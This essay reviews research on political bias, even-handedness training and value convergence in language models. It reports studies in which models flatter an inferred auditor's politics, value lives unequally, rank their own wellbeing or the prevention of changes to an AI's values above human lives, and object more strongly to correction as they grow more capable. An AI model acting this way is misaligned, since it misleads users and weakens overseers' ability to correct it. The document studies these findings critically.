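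*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies Anthropic's public test to newer models and adds a new test. The new test covers 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and includes requests like "Tell me how bad X is" for both topics in a pair. GPT-5.5 scores each pair of replies for "sentiment consistency", meaning that the rhetoric and framing treat the two topics alike, and scores each reply for how directly it helps. The researchers call the average of the helpfulness scores "helpfulness consistency", but it measures how much the model helps, not whether it helps both sides equally. A model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped both.

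Phan and colleagues also placed some of the models on a scale of American politics by having them choose between policy proposals. Joe Biden is at −9.4 on this scale and Donald Trump at +9.7, based on a language model's simulation of their choices.

| | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness | Policy position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% | −8.0 |
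| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% | not given |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% | +3.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% | −8.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% | −5.0 |

Three of the commercial models scored about 90% on Anthropic's test but only about 40% on sentiment consistency. They usually helped both sides, but in different tones. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

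The table also shows that a model's own political lean is a poor guide to how it treats other views. A model can favor one side's policies and still write a good speech for the other side. Grok 4.3 was closest to the middle of the policy scale but did worst on Anthropic's test, while GPT-5.5 was nearly as far left as Biden and scored 90%.

Consistency training is the researchers' method for improving both tone and helpfulness. They trained the 14B Qwen 3 model with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half were questions about how good or bad a particular position or person is, and the reward depended on how helpful the reply was. The other half were open-ended requests to describe a disputed topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two replies, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge then placed the trained model's reply between them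 on a scale from 1 to 5.

On the open requests, the reward is the score for balance multiplied by the score for helpfulness. A reply in the middle of the scale gets 4 for balance, and one at either end gets 1. A helpful reply gets 3 for helpfulness, a noncommittal one gets 1, and a useless one gets 0. A balanced, helpful reply therefore earns 12, a balanced but noncommittal one earns 4, and a helpful but heavily slanted one earns 3. Because the scores are multiplied, the model can't earn a high reward by being vague.

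Instructions alone did not resolve the conflict between declining to take sides and helping both sides. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's own text on even-handedness raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. The model's answers became more balanced by becoming less committal.

Training improved results on the researchers' own test partly through practice, since "Tell me how good X is" appears in both the training prompts and the test. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test is more convincing because its requests are worded very differently. Training also made the model treat people more equally. The researchers inferred from its choices how many lives of people with one political orientation it would trade for those of moderates. This exchange rate typically differed from one-to-one by a factor of about 28 before training and about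 5 afterwards, which is still far from equal treatment.

The definition of balance also depends on the two slanted replies that mark the ends of the judge's scale. If one is more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifts, and the model learns to treat the shifted midpoint as neutral. The topics come from American and Western politics, so the method would need new topics elsewhere.

Newer commercial models have not become steadily more neutral. The average of sentiment consistency and helpfulness was 40.8% for GPT-4, rose to 64.7% for GPT-5, fell to 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and recovered to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Opus had a higher sentiment consistency (48.6%) than any later Claude model that Phan and colleagues tested, but only because it helped so little, with a helpfulness score of 24.4%. Most of these companies do not disclose model sizes, and training methods changed with every release,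 so the effect of size can't be separated from other differences between the models. In the Qwen experiment, which held size constant, training alone raised the 14B model's sentiment consistency by 41 points, while the best and worst of the current commercial models in the main comparison were 22 points apart.

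## Whether agreement among larger models is a sign of wiser values

A model that treats both sides evenly can still hold foolish opinions, and a one-sided model can be right. So even if size doesn't make models more neutral, it might improve the opinions themselves. An optimist could argue as follows:

1. Larger models know more and reason better than smaller ones.
2. As models grow, their opinions become firmer and more alike.
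3. When better-informed judges come to agree, the best explanation is that they are getting closer to the right answer.
4. Larger models therefore have wiser values.

A wise judge of political and moral questions would be well informed, apply the same standards to everyone, change its answer when the reasons change, and be unsure where there is room for doubt. A model isn't wiser just because it agrees with whoever is assessing it.

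Size clearly helps with knowledge, but the evidence on the other qualities is mixed. Ajayi and colleagues tested something close to responsiveness to reasons by checking whether models chose an outcome more often as it improved. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion, which had a single ladder of outcomes. If informed people disagree about how large the state should be, a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.99 holds a firmer opinion than one that gives it 0.6, but it may be less wise.

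### How alike larger models' values become

The main evidence of growing agreement comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes. They compared every pair of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of utilities are proportional. As models' scores on the MMLU exam rose, their utilities became more similar, and the spread of utilities among models with similar scores fell.

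The researchers also mapped the models' politics. They had models choose between 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and had Llama 3.3 70B make the same choices in the role of more than 30 politicians and typical party members. They then used a statistical method to plot the models and simulated politicians on the two axes along which their choices differed most. The main axis separated left from right, and most of the models sat close together, in line with earlier reports of a left lean. The map may exaggerate how tightly the models cluster. Tuned models tend to overstate the differences between political groups when they imitate them, and if the simulated politicians are too far apart, the models will look closer together by comparison.

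Some of the convergence could come from less random error in the larger models' results. Suppose all the models had the same underlying utilities, but random error made up half the variation in the small models' fitted utilities and a tenth of it in the large models'. Two small models would correlate at 0.5 and two large ones at 0.9, even though all of them had the same values. Many of the outcomes, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or the gift of a kayak, are also uncontroversial, so two models can agree on much of the ranking without agreeing about anything people dispute.

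Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the convergence comes from pretraining on overlapping data, and they do not treat it as a sign of wisdom. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) offers a similar explanation for the left lean shared by the models it tested. The idea is plausible because different pretraining datasets have similar political content, but similar post-training could also have made these chat models more alike.

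### Why agreement needs independent judges

The idea that agreement points to the truth has a mathematical basis in the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and adding more such judges raises this figure towards 100%. Five copies of one judge always vote together, so their majority is right only 60% of the time. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous verdict has an 88% probability of being right when the five judges are independent, but still only 60% when they are copies.

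Language models fall somewhere between these cases, and often close to the copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with the formula

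n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independence would have predicted 99.99%.

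Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

The most damaging result for the optimistic argument is that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was higher for more accurate pairs, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on hard questions,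 where one wrong answer seems especially plausible. Because models' errors can become more alike as the models improve, growing agreement doesn't show that they are right.

Agreement among larger models adds little evidence that their values are wiser, because the models are trained on much the same text. That text contains the arguments of millions of people, which may make a model's opinions worth considering, but this depends on how well the individual model evaluates those arguments. Agreement would be stronger evidence if developers with different aims trained models on separate text and the models still converged.

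Grok is the closest thing to a test of whether this agreement depends on developers' choices, because its developer, xAI, set out to make an "anti-woke" alternative to other models. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok's average was slightly, but not significantly, right of centre. A developer's choices may therefore be enough to make a model differ from the others.

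Models may also agree because they adjust their answers in the same way to suit whoever appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the questioner appeared to be a conservative Republican. The models furthest to the left moved most, with a correlation of 0.80, though the sample was small and those models also had the most room to move. Agreement among models that adjust their answers to suit the questioner is poor evidence that the answers are right.

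### Questions of fact and questions of value

According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the jury theorem also requires that voters choose between two alternatives, one of them correct, and that each voter is more likely than not to choose the correct one. Political questions may not meet these conditions. If each of the five judges were right only 40% of the time, their majority would be right 32% of the time, and adding more judges would lower that percentage.

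Whether human activity is warming the planet is a question with a correct answer, which people can check against measurements. A model with more scientific knowledge should be more likely to give that answer, so agreement among such models could reflect the truth. But two people who accept all the same measurements can still disagree about how much today's taxpayers should give up for people born in 2100.

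How large the state should be depends even more on values. Facts matter here too, such as how a tax affects employment, but people must still weigh security against freedom from interference. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. If they don't, agreement among models can't be a sign that the models are approaching correct answers. Even if they do, people don't agree on what the answers are, so nobody can check that models are right more often than wrong.

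If facts favoured one side of politics, training a model to tell truth from falsehood might be enough to shift its opinions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They used reward models, which score text so that developers can train other models to produce more of what scores well. They trained Pythia base models of 160M, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on each of four datasets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each pairing a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic.

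In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. This is a cleaner comparison of sizes than most, because the Pythia models share their pretraining text and received the same further training. But the gap could also have grown because larger models spread all their scores further apart, and the results are reward model scores, not answers to political questions.

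Fulay and colleagues could not explain the lean. A simple model that looked only at short word sequences reproduced it on one of the four datasets but not on the others, so style probably accounts for the result on that dataset alone. Their breakdown by topic is more revealing. The table shows the score for right-wing statements minus the score for left-wing ones, calculated from their regression results. The ordinary reward models had learned from human preferences instead of true and false statements. The two columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

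| | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

If knowledge of the facts had caused the lean, the lean should have been strongest where scientific evidence favours one side. Yet the truth-trained models leaned much further left on labour unions than on climate change, and leaned right on the death penalty. Removing climate questions from the training data may have weakened the climate result, but that doesn't explain why learning facts about science and everyday life would make a model favour unions.

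Two later papers take these results as a sign that uncontroversial training goals can have political effects. *IssueBench* (2025), a study of bias in writing assistance, cites them as a possible explanation for the Democratic lean it found in all the models it tested on 20 American issues. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes much further and argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. In his view, honesty brings a model closer to scientific consensus, which the far right more often rejects, and avoiding harm and treating people fairly are mainly progressive concerns. He concludes that researchers who want to remove the lean are arguing against the purpose of such training.

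Hagendorff suggests that training models to be truthful moves them left because it makes them accept the scientific consensus on matters such as climate. Fulay and colleagues' results by topic do not fit that explanation well. His argument about harmlessness is a more plausible account of how the lean arises, but it gives little support to the view that agreement among larger models is a sign of wiser values. He acknowledges that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' guidelines leave these out. A model trained on one list of values will favour the politics that goes with that list, which doesn't show that the list is the right one. He also attributes the lean to post-training and does not claim that larger models discover better values on their own.

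### Whether scale makes values worse

A pessimist could start from the same trends and argue that scale makes bad values firmer and harder to change. The best-known evidence is the way GPT-4o's choices imply different values for different people's lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model to choose between outcomes involving various numbers of people and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

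Here U is the utility of saving N lives, a is how quickly utility rises with N, and b is the utility of saving one life. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist's, by finding the numbers at which two groups' utilities are equal. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

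The formula can turn a modest difference in utility into a large exchange rate. In an invented example, a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. N American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, so N is about 10. If a were 1, the same difference in b would give a rate of about 3. A model whose utilities change little with the number of lives will therefore appear to value lives in different countries very unequally.

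The result also depends on forcing a choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. They averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so this wasn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the ranking is partly a way of breaking ties. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes a similar case about models' left lean. A tie-breaker could still do harm if a model had to allocate scarce medical help and couldn't answer "No preference". But it is weaker evidence of bad values than a ranking from a model that was free to treat lives equally.

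The setting also affects how much more a model values one outcome than another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five tuned models choose between outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for a typical pair, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. A shift of that size would not cancel a tenfold difference between countries, though the two studies calculate their rates differently.

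The smallest of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B, changed least between settings (1.69 times), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most (3.68 times). When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but it never did so when no task was stated. Five models can't establish a trend, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models converge on one set of values.

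None of this shows that scale made GPT-4o's valuations worse, because the published exchange rates are for that model alone. Mazeika and colleagues did find a trend in how models rate outcomes that would give an AI more power. More capable models tended to be more averse to coercive power, the kind that relies on physical force. Models rated other kinds of power moderately favourably, regardless of capability. This is the best evidence in the study against the pessimist, although some capable models remained fairly favourable to coercive power. Part of the trend could arise because more capable models choose more consistently, since the same aversion would produce a weaker correlation between utility and coercive power in a model that chose more erratically.

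Less reassuringly, more capable models objected more to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as a decline in corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. It would be a problem if a model's values were bad and its developer wanted to change them. But most of these preferences may be sensible. A model that prefers curing a disease to spreading it has good reason to reject a future in which it prefers the opposite, and a model that understands the question better may object more strongly for that reason. The researchers add that their results do not show current models actively resisting change.

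It is also unclear how much these rankings guide beyond the choices used to measure them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes for seven tuned models, and these rankings predicted 94% of the models' further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try harder raised the quality in 76.8% of comparisons.

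Harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, so some values can affect performance. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations. Still, their own result is a reason not to treat GPT-4o's exchange rates as goals it would work towards.

### What this means for the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal is a claim about what is possible, so it is compatible with capable models tending to agree under current training. If every developer trains on similar text and rewards similar behaviour, capable models will end up with similar values even if very different ones were available. Refuting the thesis would require showing that no method of training could produce a highly capable model with bad goals.

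A few experiments show models of the same size taking on different values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles drawn from census data. The 8B model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), models tuned to the right or to the left gave policy advice that leaned the same way. These results fit the thesis but support only a small part of it, because they concern stated preferences in models of ordinary ability. The thesis also covers the final goals of systems far more intelligent than any person.

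The cause of the growing aversion to coercive power affects which values capable systems are likely to have. The aversion might persist in more capable models however developers train them if it comes from a better understanding of what coercion does to people. If it comes from post-training that rewards harmlessness, it will last only as long as developers keep rewarding it and the training keeps working. Post-training is a plausible explanation, because in Nguyen's coin-toss experiment a preference for harmless tasks was nearly absent from base models and grew with size mainly in tuned ones. Comparing attitudes to coercive power in base and tuned models of several sizes would help separate the two explanations.
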